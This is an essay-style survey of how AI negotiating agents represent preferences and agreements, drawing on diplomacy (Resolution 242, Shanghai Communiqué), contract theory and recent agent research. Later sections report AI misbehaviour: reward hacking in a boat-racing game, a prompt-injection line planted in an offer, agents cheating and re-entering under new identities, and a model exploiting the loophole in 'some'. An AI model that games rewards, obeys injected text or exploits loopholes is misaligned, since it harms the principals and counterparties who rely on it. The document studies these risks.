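# Formal representations of values and contracts for AI negotiating agents

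## What a negotiating agent has to represent

In automated negotiation, software makes, judges and accepts offers on behalf of a person, firm or state. The software is called the negotiating agent, and the party it acts for is the principal. Researchers have worked on such agents since the 1980s, for uses that include online commerce and electricity distribution, and people have recently begun using language models to bargain over their belongings. The agent needs some representation of what its principal wants, and both sides need some record of what they agreed. Human negotiators often leave much of both unstated. Researchers disagree about how much must be made explicit for software, and in what kind of terms.

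### An order for 100 meals

Suppose an office manager wants 100 meals for a company event and sends an agent to bargain with a caterer's agent. The agents have to settle the price (8, 10 or 12 dollars a meal), the delivery (week 1, 2 or 3), and whether the caterer will take 10% off the bill if the food comes late. Each of these is an issue. The literature calls the choices within an issue its "values", but "option" is safer here because "value" also means what people hold important. Picking one option for every issue gives a possible deal, and the set of all possible deals is the deal space, which has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 deals in this example. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) writes the general case as Ω = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ, where Dⱼ is the list of options for issue j and m is the number of issues. An offer is a proposal of one deal in Ω.

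The agents also need a protocol, the rules about who may send what and when. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) compares a protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces, and a strategy to the way a player picks the next move. The survey *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes alternating offers, one of the best-known protocols for two parties. The agents take turns, and an agent whose turn it is can accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or break off.

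Breaking off has consequences too. If the talks fail, the office manager will buy cold sandwiches from a supermarket. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible deal a number, higher for deals the party prefers, and the number that belongs to the sandwiches is the manager's reservation value. Her agent should refuse anything that scores lower. (Vente and colleagues use the term for the worst proposal that still beats having no deal, which draws the line in practically the same place.)

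In one possible negotiation, the buyer's agent opens with the manager's favourite deal, which is 8 dollars a head in week 1 with the discount. The caterer's agent counters with 12 dollars in week 3 and no discount. Each agent then concedes a week, so the buyer's agent proposes 8 dollars in week 2 with the discount, and the caterer's agent proposes 12 dollars in week 2 without it. The manager would rather serve sandwiches than pay 12 dollars a head, so her agent cannot accept and instead offers 10 dollars in week 2 with the discount. The caterer's agent accepts because it was about to propose the same deal, since the kitchen is rarely late and the discount therefore costs the caterer little. The office owes 1,000 dollars, or 900 if the food is late.

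The agents exchanged five offers and an acceptance but gave no reasons, and neither needed to know much. MiCRO, the strategy that Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extend to several parties, sorts all possible deals from best to worst for its principal. It proposes the next deal down the list only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has; otherwise it repeats an old one. It accepts any offer that is at least as good as the lowest deal it is then willing to propose and does not fall below the reservation value. The agent needs a complete ranking and a point in it at which to stop, but does not need to score the deals numerically. MiCRO came second of 15 entrants in the 2023 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a regular tournament for such programs. Its inventors took such successes as a sign that the tournament's traditional test problems may be too simple, and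 they do not recommend the strategy for practical use.

### Values, preferences and agreements

The office manager has reasons for ranking the deals as she does. Perhaps the food ran out last year, and she wants the staff to feel looked after. Perhaps she also thinks that a small local firm should get a fair price. These are values, things she considers important that can give reasons for her preferences. A preference is a comparison between outcomes, such as preferring 10 dollars in week 1 to 8 dollars in week 3. The agreement is what both sides signed up to, and it need not include their reasons.

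These are easy to confuse, and an agent that has a record of only one of them will be unable to answer some offers. Suppose the caterer's agent offers a vegetarian menu at 9 dollars. A ranking of the original 18 deals doesn't include it, but the manager's concern for her staff might settle the matter if, say, half of them are vegetarians. But an agent can't tell from "look after the staff" whether a week's delay is worth 2 dollars a meal, so someone has to work that out before the agent can answer an offer.

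An agreement also has to hold when preferences change. Once the caterer's agent has accepted, the caterer owes 100 meals in week 2, even if a richer client calls the next morning. The caterer has made a commitment, which is an obligation to another party to bring something about if a stated condition holds. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that designers would build agents to keep their explicit public commitments, and assumed nothing about how those commitments relate to private preferences. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also separates commitments from preferences, but does not assume that agents keep their commitments. Its model starts with private information about each player's preferences and circumstances, followed by a contract and then a separate stage in which the players perform or break it.

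Software for testing negotiators often builds in this division. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as bargainers, the agent receives a structured message each round. One part is a private context containing the agent's role and its reservation price, which is the highest price it should pay or the lowest it should accept. Another part contains the state of the bargaining: the round, the currently legal moves, and the agent's last offer.

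### What makes a representation formal

A formal representation is a statement in a language whose grammar and meaning are fixed precisely enough for a machine to check. Both are necessary. Vente and colleagues contrast two messages that an agent might receive, "assert(isAlly,A,B)" and "propose(yes,yes,no,4,3,no)". A fixed grammar lets the receiving program distinguish the claim about an alliance from the offer and split each into its parts, but it does not define what "isAlly" commits anybody to. FIPA ACL, a common standard for messages between agents, has this limitation because it fixes no language for the subject under negotiation and leaves each agent to interpret the content. Two catering agents could agree that a message is an offer and still disagree about whether a delivery is "late" if 90 of the 100 meals arrive on time.

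If enough of the message format is fixed in advance, a simple program can catch many faults without knowing anything about catering. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) defines such a format for alternating offers. Every offer must include a task identifier, a turn number, an option for each issue and a final turn. The turn number must be one higher than the last, and nobody may change the deadline after the start. A program that reads these fields can reject an offer made out of turn.

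Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give an example of a whole contract in both forms. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. In words, the travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, may disclose the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better. In symbols, where x is the record of the task so far:

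x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

The sign ∧ means "and", ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and the last clause covers every booking of a hotel h for a night n at an amount m. A program can test all of this against the record. The rating is harder to define, because no formula settles whether a hotel suits a family. The parties therefore agree when they sign to use a particular language model with a particular prompt, and to treat the rating it produces as correct. The clause is exact, but somebody could well dispute the rating it depends on.

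A machine's approval also has a narrow scope. In *TradeWar* (2026), a simulated trade negotiation, an algorithm checks before an agent signs that each proposal names the right parties, uses a permitted type of term, keeps its number within bounds, and is consistent with what the agent currently intends. A feasible but poor deal can pass all of these checks. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that their own contracts have a similar limit. Translating the parties' intentions into formal clauses is a substantial task in itself, and strict enforcement will not fix an agreement that has the wrong clauses.

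### Four demands on a representation

An ideal representation would express everything the principal cares about, take little effort to elicit from her, be quick to compute with, and reveal nothing to the other side. These requirements conflict, and the proposals differ mostly in which ones they sacrifice.

If the company event falls at the end of week 3, late food is a nuisance on an order for week 1 and a disaster on an order for week 3, so the worth of the discount depends on the delivery week. A common kind of utility function cannot represent that dependence because it scores each issue separately and adds up the scores. Vente and colleagues remark that assumptions which make utility functions easier to compute with almost always make them less expressive. Any function that gives each deal a single number also makes every pair of deals comparable, because any two numbers can be compared.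 *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (2012) allows for two outcomes that an agent cannot compare, where neither is at least as good as the other.

Computation becomes a problem because the number of possible deals multiplies with each added issue. The catering example has only 18 deals, but 20 goods to divide already make more than a million possible bundles, as the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) point out, and a table with a number for each soon becomes impractical. Many languages are more compact than a table, but *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) notes that none can express every possible ranking compactly. The 18 catering deals have 18! strict rankings, about 6.4 quadrillion, and it takes 53 bits to tell them all apart. For the outcomes of 20 yes-or-no issues, it takes about 19 million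 bits. A language that uses only a few hundred bits can therefore express only a tiny fraction of the rankings, and its designer has to assume that real preferences fall within that fraction because they have some structure. For instance, the manager's view of the discount may depend on the delivery week but not on the price.

Someone then has to get this information from the principal. Comparing every pair of eighteen deals takes 153 questions, and few office managers will answer that many about lunch. Vente and colleagues list the difficulty of eliciting preferences among the main obstacles to wider use of negotiating agents. In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted for about five minutes with the company's model Claude about what they like to read, and agents then traded books for them. The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the employee's on 61% of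 pairs. Anthropic fairly calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, though random guessing would agree on about 50%. The company also found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

Privacy matters because the information that makes an agent useful to its principal is also useful to her opponent. If the caterer's agent knew that the manager would pay 10 dollars, it would have no reason to consider 8. Vente and colleagues report that users trust an agent whose behaviour they can predict, but an opponent who can predict the agent can exploit it, so the agent should be predictable only to its own user. Secrecy can also leave both sides with a worse deal. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Sajja and colleagues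 note that self-interested negotiators with private information generally cannot reach such a deal, since each has an incentive to withhold information. For example, the manager and the caterer might settle on week 1 without a discount, although both would have preferred week 2 with a discount, because neither suggested it for fear of looking flexible.

One response is to let agents exchange reasons as well as offers, an approach called argumentation-based negotiation. Vente and colleagues present it as a way to address a weakness of exchanging offers alone, which usually assumes that each side's preferences are complete and fixed before the talks begin. In a trade union negotiation, for example, the value of an outcome is open to debate. But an agent that argues has to interpret, weigh and produce arguments, and every honest reason it gives reveals something about its principal to the opponent.

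### From separate goals to bargaining in prose

Some early research on negotiation between computers treated it as a way to share out tasks inside one system that had an overall utility to maximise. Jeffrey Rosenschein, first with Genesereth in 1985 and later with Gilad Zlotkin, belonged to a group who started instead from machines built by different people for different ends, each with its own utility function and no common goal, even an implicit one. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, a husband and wife own one car and both have to get to work. Each has a workable plan that involves taking the car, but together they need a joint plan in which he drops her off and drives on, doing some extra work because of her.

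Zlotkin and Rosenschein defined a goal as a set of acceptable states of the world, which the designer could specify with a formula in first-order logic. In a toy world of blocks, the formula ¬Clear(R) describes all the states in which something sits on top of block R. The utility of a deal was the cost of achieving the goal alone minus the expected cost of the agent's share in the joint plan. This definition was precise, but it avoided the hard parts of the catering case by assuming that goals were given in advance and that an agent either achieved its goal or did not. It therefore could not express a preference like "8 dollars is better than 10, but 10 will do". Zlotkin and Rosenschein did recognize that an opponent may find some parts of a representation easier to guess than others. For example, two drivers at a crossroads can infer each other's goals from their lanes, but not how much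 each cares about getting through.

Language models let a principal give an agent instructions in prose instead of a utility function. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace experiment, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they liked to bargain, and their answers became written instructions for their agents. According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, 69 employees with 100 dollars each took part, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars without consulting anyone. Such instructions are easy to obtain and can express nearly anything, but no program can check that an agent has understood them.

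Researchers who build such systems have mostly recorded the deal itself in fixed fields. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents persuade one another in free text but submit offers and replies through separate structured commands. *PieArena* (2026), which pits language models against people, recognises a deal only after one side has sent the terms in machine-readable form and the other has sent back the same terms. A party that had understood something else can declare a misunderstanding, which ends the talks. The prose may matter less than it seems to in such settings. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents that could exchange only numerical offers, without messages, still reached agreement in 96.4% of cases, and different companies' models kept their characteristic differences in how they split the gains. Sajja and colleagues instead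 let the contract itself be prose, which leaves room for conditions and gaps that no fixed list of issues could hold.

The designer of a negotiating agent must decide whether the agent should represent what its principal wants as numbers, as a ranking, as the values behind the ranking, or as the principal's own words. The designer must also decide how the parties should represent what they have agreed, so that each can tell later whether the other has kept to it.

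## Why human negotiators leave terms vague

Human negotiators often sign agreements that leave unclear exactly what each side owes, sometimes on purpose. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording deliberately left open so that parties who disagree can both accept it. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, the parties typically keep the contradictory positions they started with. Defenders of the practice think a negotiator who rejects a vague text will often end up with no text, and only rarely with a clearer one.

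### "Territories occupied"

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured East Jerusalem, the West Bank, the Gaza Strip, the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights. That November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a British draft as *Resolution 242 (1967)*. It calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", an end to belligerency, and respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The withdrawal clause has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", and the resolution doesn't list the places it covers.

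The record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), shows that delegates interpreted the phrase differently. Before the vote, India's delegate said he took it to mean all the territories, and he named them. After the vote, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, answered that the negotiators had discussed such adjectives and place names at length and had deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing anyone's bargaining position. The French delegate relied on the equally official French version, "des territoires occupés", which he considered unambiguous. "Des" can mean "of the" in French. *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* (Lapidoth, 1992) quotes an American official as saying that Britain and the United States complained about this and learned that French offered no other solution. Lord Caradon, who had sponsored the draft for Britain, did not endorse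 any of these readings. He called the wording clear and said each delegation spoke only for itself about what it meant.

The best evidence that the Council needed the vagueness comes from delegates who disliked it. India, Mali and Nigeria had their own draft, which required withdrawal from all the occupied territories. Nigeria's delegate conceded that the parties to the conflict did not accept that draft even enough to be ready to cooperate with the envoy it would have created. France would also have preferred a more explicit text but concluded that the Council could not agree on one. These governments had no motive to flatter the British wording, so their statements are fairly strong evidence that the Council could not have agreed on a precise resolution that month.

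Lapidoth calls the vague resolution the cornerstone of every stage of the Arab-Israeli settlement up to 1992, including the Camp David frameworks of 1978, the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty of 1979 and the Madrid conference of 1991. Israel withdrew from all of Sinai when it made peace with Egypt. The Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians also cite the resolution, but the two sides continued to dispute the phrase.

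Both camps now maintain that the text is clear. McHugo (2002), in *Resolution 242*, argues for full withdrawal. He compares the text to a notice that dogs must be on the lead near ponds in the park, which covers all dogs and all ponds without using the word "all". He also counts ten of the fifteen Council members as having put the full-withdrawal reading on the record, though he infers this from less direct remarks for four of them, and the American delegate said that he had voted for the resolution and not for every speech. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN whom McHugo quotes, argues that Israel need not withdraw from all the territory, because the Soviet Union tried to insert "all" and failed. Forty years after the vote, Lynk's *Conceived in Law* still listed three rival readings: full withdrawal, minor changes to the border, and permission for Israel to keep some of the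 land.

### "All Chinese on either side"

When President Nixon went to China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan and had a treaty to defend it. The two sides could not agree about Taiwan, so their joint statement, the Shanghai Communiqué, gives each side's position separately. China declared that the government in Beijing was the sole legal government of China and that Taiwan was a province of China. In the text reproduced by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States acknowledged that all Chinese on either side of the strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and said that it "does not challenge that position".

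A government can acknowledge that people hold a belief without sharing it. As PBS notes, the American sentence also avoids the question of who should govern the one China, which was what Beijing and Taipei were fighting about. Beijing could treat "does not challenge" as something close to assent, and Washington could tell Taiwan's friends that it had recognised nothing new. The drafters paid attention to small differences in wording. In a draft of October 1971, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, the United States merely "takes note" of the Chinese position. The paragraph on American troops is just as careful. Their withdrawal from Taiwan is an "ultimate objective", and the United States will reduce their number as tension in the area diminishes, but the paragraph gives no date and names nobody to judge the tension.

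Washington and Beijing opened diplomatic relations in 1979. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*, both governments said that the principles of sovereignty and non-interference they had confirmed in 1972 still governed their relations, and China repeated that Taiwan was its internal affair. The wording had therefore lasted ten years, even though Washington had changed which government it recognised and neither side had changed its position on Taiwan's status, the question the wording was written to avoid.

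### What negotiators gain by it

Leaders have to defend a deal at home, and a vague phrase lets each of them describe it differently. In July 2022, during their war, Russia and Ukraine signed up to an arrangement with Turkey and the UN that let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. The text mixes the vocabulary of treaties ("shall", "the Parties") with softer terms ("will"), and lawyers disagreed about whether it was a treaty. Soldatenko (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Black Sea Grain Agreement*, thinks the ambiguity was probably deliberate. Ukraine generally avoided publicly admitting that it had concluded any agreement with Russia, and both sides wanted flexibility in a war that neither could predict. He judges that the deal would likely not have existed without this flexibility, which also made it fragile. Russia struck the port of Odesa the day after signing, and left the deal in July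 2023.

Vagueness also postpones a dispute. The parties can act at once on what they agree about, such as sending an envoy or shipping wheat, and leave the rest for later, when it may be easier to settle. They risk never settling it. The dispute over the West Bank remains unsettled, although the one over Sinai was resolved within twelve years.

Secrecy is the most important benefit of vague terms for a negotiator who must bargain again. To agree on an exact term, each side has to reveal roughly the limit of what it would accept, whereas a vague term lets both keep their limits private. Economists have found the same motive in commerce. Kathryn Spier (1992) analysed contracts in which one party knows more than the other about a risk but doesn't mention it, because doing so would reveal that knowledge. For example, if the caterer's agent proposes detailed terms for an oven failure, the office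 manager will start to wonder whether the oven is reliable.

### Agreeing without saying so

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people bargain when they cannot talk at all, or cannot talk frankly, which he called tacit bargaining. In one of his informal experiments, people had to meet a partner in New York on a given day, with no place or hour arranged and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked pairs to name the same side of a coin, 36 of 42 people said heads.

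When two people try to name the same side of a coin without talking, heads works because each expects the other to expect it, even though it is no better than tails. Schelling called an option with this property a focal point. Focal points also help in bargaining, where interests conflict. If a manager and a caterer would both prefer any price from 9 to 11 dollars to no deal, each could hold out indefinitely for a slightly better price, so they need a reason to settle on one number. Ten is round and halfway between their opening offers, so each can concede to that point without seeming ready to concede further. Schelling thought limits in war worked the same way. Armies could keep to "no poison gas" without negotiating it, but a rule of "only a little gas" would give them no obvious place to stop.

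So people can settle much of an agreement without writing it down if the same things seem obvious to both. Many of Schelling's subjects lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and took trains to New York that arrived at Grand Central, whereas someone who had always arrived by ship might have waited at the docks.

### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Diplomats choose to be vague, but according to several decades of economic theory, businesses can't avoid it. A complete contingent contract would specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Each uncertain event, such as a van breaking down, a date moving or a guest having an allergy, doubles the number of situations, so listing them all soon becomes as impractical as making a table of every possible deal.

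Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons nobody writes a complete contract. People fail to imagine some events and don't think others are worth the trouble of covering. The parties can also observe some facts that a court couldn't verify. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. Their example is a $200 order for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday, which omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

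Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) shows how leaving terms out of a contract can discourage investment. In the model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract, and each then invests in the relationship before learning what the goods are worth to the buyer and cost the seller. Both can see these amounts, but a court can see only whether the goods changed hands and who paid what. The contract can therefore do little more than fix one price for trade and another for no trade. When the original terms turn out badly, the parties renegotiate, and each has to share the gains from its own investment. Suppose the caterer could spend 200 dollars on equipment that makes the order worth 300 dollars more, and expects to get half of the increase when the parties renegotiate. It would spend 200 dollars to gain 150, so it doesn't buy the equipment, and both sides lose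 a profitable improvement.

One remedy from the same literature is to agree in advance who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result, authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit. The clause assigning that authority is itself precise, and it replaces many other terms.

Some gaps would remain even if drafting were free. Parties who expect to know more next year may sensibly leave a question for renegotiation, or for a judge who will have the facts. Measurable terms can also do harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) considered teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Because scores are easier to measure than creative problem-solving, the incentive shifts effort towards drilling for the test, and a fixed salary may get better teaching. A bonus for punctual lunches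 could similarly make the food worse. This is a more serious objection to explicit terms than the cost of writing them, because it would remain even if drafting became cheaper.

### "Best efforts" and exact deadlines

Real contracts are full of words such as "reasonable" and "best effort", as the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield remarked in a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*. Lawyers call such terms standards and distinguish them from rules. A rule might require a caterer to deliver the food by noon or forfeit 10%. If the contract used a standard instead, the caterer would have to use its best efforts to be on time, and somebody would decide afterwards whether it did.

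In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), Robert Scott and George Triantis explained the choice between precise rules and vague standards by when the parties pay. A precise rule is expensive to draft, and the parties bear that cost in every contract. A vague standard is cheap to draft but expensive to litigate, and the parties pay for litigation only if they end up in court. If D is the cost of drafting, p the chance of a lawsuit and L its cost, the parties want the wording with the lowest D + pL.

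In an invented example, a company and a caterer negotiate a contract for a year of office lunches. Detailed rules would cost 400 dollars to draft and leave a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing 5,000 dollars, for an expected total of 450 dollars. A vague standard such as "best efforts" would cost 50 dollars to draft and leave a 4% chance of the same lawsuit, for an expected total of 250 dollars, so the parties should choose it. The rules would be cheaper if the chance of a lawsuit under the standard rose to 10%, which would raise the standard's expected cost to 550 dollars. They would also be cheaper if the caterer could reuse them for twenty clients, because drafting would then cost 20 dollars per client. Vague standards therefore suit unusual deals between parties who rarely sue, while detailed rules suit routine deals.

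Scott and Triantis add that a court judges with hindsight. The drafters of a rule have to foresee that the caterer's kitchen might flood, whereas a judge applying "best efforts" knows whether it flooded and what the caterer did about it. But the judge may decide wrongly, and a party may exploit the uncertainty in the meantime. Hadfield also warned in the talk that gaps encourage each side to take advantage of the other, and that the resulting distrust makes both behave worse.

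### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply these ideas to the instructions people give to machines. Designers train many AI systems with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does in each situation. This function resembles a contract that sets a worker's pay for every possible action, and they argue that it will be incomplete for much the same reasons. In one case they cite, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle collecting points without finishing the race.

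Their main example is a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks over a vase that stands in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and neighbours supply the missing term. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She and the person who hired her both know this, which is why they were willing to sign such a short contract.

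Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the missing norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible fails if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, but it may be right if the vase is sacred to those patients. They argue that the robot needs the worker's ability to predict how the community would judge an action in context. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, because a norm belongs to a group and may differ from what any single member would like.

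They offer this as a conjecture, supported by an analogy but no experiment. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak where it involves outside penalties such as damages and dismissal, which are hard to transfer to a machine. They therefore suggest building in something like guilt, a loss attached to any action that the system predicts people would condemn. For a negotiating agent, the argument applies to two incomplete contracts. These are the deal with the caterer and the manager's instruction to get 100 meals for at most 10 dollars each, which omits, among much else, that the agent shouldn't invent a rival bid.

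### Do vague agreements last?

Vagueness may be of little use if it only gets an agreement signed. The Peace Science Digest describes a common assumption that comprehensive peace agreements are better at preventing a return to violence because they leave less ambiguity on central questions, and much research on peace agreements starts from this view.

Ramzi Badran tested something close to this with data on how long peace lasted after conflicts within states between 1946 and 2010. He rated each agreement as a whole by its structural and procedural provisions, and found that better-designed agreements were associated with significantly longer peace. The effect was strongest for agreements designed to deal with every obstacle to cooperation. This is evidence against leaving whole subjects out, but weaker evidence against vague wording, because an agreement can provide for a commission, a timetable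 and a monitor and still describe each of them vaguely.

Foday-Musa (2026), in *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, studied the wording of the 1996 Abidjan Accord, which failed to end the civil war in Sierra Leone. He interviewed 40 people with knowledge of the process about how the parties had understood the text after signing. He argues that unspecific provisions made it hard to hold anyone to account and gave those who wanted the peace to fail something to exploit. This mechanism is plausible, but he chose an accord already known to have collapsed, and one failure can't show how often accords with similar wording survive.

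Water agreements are a more favourable example of ambiguity. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, observes that many agreements over shared natural resources are ambiguous about deliveries in a crisis or who pays, and that some contain contradictory principles for dividing the resource. His example is the water agreement in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. During a drought in 1999, the two governments quarrelled over how much water Israel had to deliver, but the treaty survived.

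All such comparisons have a selection problem, because the worst conflicts may produce both the vaguest texts and the shortest peace without the vagueness shortening the peace. *Does Flexibility Promote the Implementation of Civil War Ceasefire Agreements* covers 50 ceasefire agreements from 1989 to 2008, 35 of which the parties signed while the war was still going on. The circumstances that shape these early texts may also shape the final settlement, in which case studies of the last document alone would miss part of the explanation. More fundamentally, a study of signed agreements cannot test the diplomats' main claim, that a clearer text would have gone unsigned. Testing it would require comparing vague agreements with talks that broke down over precise ones, and none of these studies does so. The evidence supports thorough agreements over thin ones where the parties could have had either.

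### What vagueness depends on

The successes above relied partly on shared background that was not in the text. The worker and her employer both knew what people think of broken vases, and Schelling's travellers knew the same station. Without such background, each side will fill a gap in the agreement differently, even when both act in good faith.

The parties also need to keep dealing with each other. The United States and China could leave Taiwan unsettled in 1972 partly because they meant to go on talking, and they returned to the subject in 1979 and 1982. A caterer who hopes for next month's order will read "best efforts" generously. The parties to the grain deal could rely less on continued dealings. Either side could veto its extension, and Soldatenko thought the deal lasted mainly because of how each party currently weighed its benefits and drawbacks, with the law of treaties contributing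 little.

Finally, when the parties disagree about what the words mean, someone must be able to decide, and both parties must accept the decision. "Best efforts" works in commerce because a court can rule on what it requires. Whether software agents can count on any of these supports is disputed, and diplomats often lack the last one. The grain deal had no compulsory way to settle disputes. Resolution 242 asked the Secretary-General to appoint a representative to promote agreement between the parties, but it gave the representative no power to rule on which territories the Council had meant.

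## The argument that agents need explicit terms

Vague agreements between people depend on shared background, continued dealings, and someone who can rule on what the words mean. Some researchers expect software agents to have too little of all three, and conclude that agents must spell out their deals. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument furthest. It presents a programming language in which agents can write down a deal, and calls agreements in ordinary language ambiguous and unenforceable. It argues that for trustworthy coordination, "the output of negotiation must be a formal object", which software can analyse, verify and execute.

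The argument has five premises, scattered over several works:

1. Two agents may lack the shared background that lets people fill a gap in the same way.
2. Operators can copy an agent or shut it down, so the risk of a bad reputation restrains it only weakly.
3. An opponent can manipulate an agent through the text it reads.
4. Agents deal too fast and too often for a person to settle each dispute.
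5. A third party can enforce only terms that it can identify.

### Shared background

The worker who walked around the vase and the person who hired her knew the same norms because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, they had not each lived alone on a desert island. Two agents from different companies may have fewer norms in common.

One objection is that language models pick up much of the same background from human text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 20 models on problems like Schelling's. The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and the study measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told just to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told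 to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture.

Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to or above the human level in both sets. More reasoning did not help. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help the players coordinate if the other player sees the list in a different order.

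So the premise is too strong as a general claim about agents. Models from the same family coordinated especially well, and two agents built on the same model may share more background than two strangers do. But the manager's agent may not know which model the caterer uses, and agents can safely rely on a shared assumption only if both know they share it. Aharon and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that models have the same cultural background as people.

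### Reputation

Reputation gives people a reason to keep agreements, since a caterer who cheats one client may lose others through bad reviews. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) doubt that reputation works this way for agents that people can start and stop at will, and whose promises may therefore not be credible. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that anyone with a copy of a model can run many instances of it at once, and that only a tie to particular hardware could guarantee that an instance is unique.

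Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice that such an agent faces. In each period it can serve its customers honestly or take their money and start again with a worse reputation, perhaps under a new name. Let v be the business it handles, f its fee as a share of v, c the cost of doing the work well, θ the share of v that it could steal, and R the cost of starting again. The agent may also have to deposit a share s of v, which it forfeits if it cheats. If tying up each dollar of the deposit costs it a, the payoffs in that period are:

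honest: fv − asv − c

cheating: (θ − s)v − R

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 dollars of catering orders a month for a 10% fee. Doing the job properly costs it 200 dollars. It could instead steal 60% of the money, but would then need 500 dollars to start again. Without a deposit, the agent earns 800 dollars this month by being honest and 5,500 by cheating, so it will stay honest only if its reputation is worth more than 4,700 dollars in future business. If it must deposit half of the 10,000 dollars, at a cost of 2 cents per dollar, it earns 700 dollars by being honest and 500 by cheating, so honesty pays more even this month. In this model, a better reputation also gives the agent more to steal, because it attracts more business.

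Besides deposits, another reply to the premise is to give agents lasting identities. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a permanent identifier and a public record of feedback. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which gossip and reputation stabilised cooperation even when the feedback was noisy, though it treats fake identities as a basic threat. Gatta and colleagues note that a blockchain identifier may not lead to anyone who would suffer for misconduct. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore discusses binding agents to the identities of their principals, so that existing laws could apply more broadly. That seems the better remedy where privacy permits it, because a principal such as the caterer has a kitchen and a bank account and can't return next month under a new identity.

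None of this requires a formal contract, because a deposit can back a promise written in prose as long as somebody can decide whether the agent has broken it. That is easy to decide if the money is missing, but harder if the caterer promised its "best efforts".

### Manipulation through text

An agent may mistake part of its opponent's message for an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, the caterer could exploit this by adding a line to its offer saying that all buyers' agents must accept prices up to 12 dollars. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Gopinathan and colleagues cite both weaknesses in arguing for explicit terms. They also support their argument with an existing defence for single agents, which turns prompts into programs so that untrusted text cannot alter them.

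Agents can also exploit vague wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. In a separate test, the same model always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. The researchers gave the models the conflicting goal, so the result doesn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. But a negotiating agent also has a goal that conflicts with the other party's, since it works for one side. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

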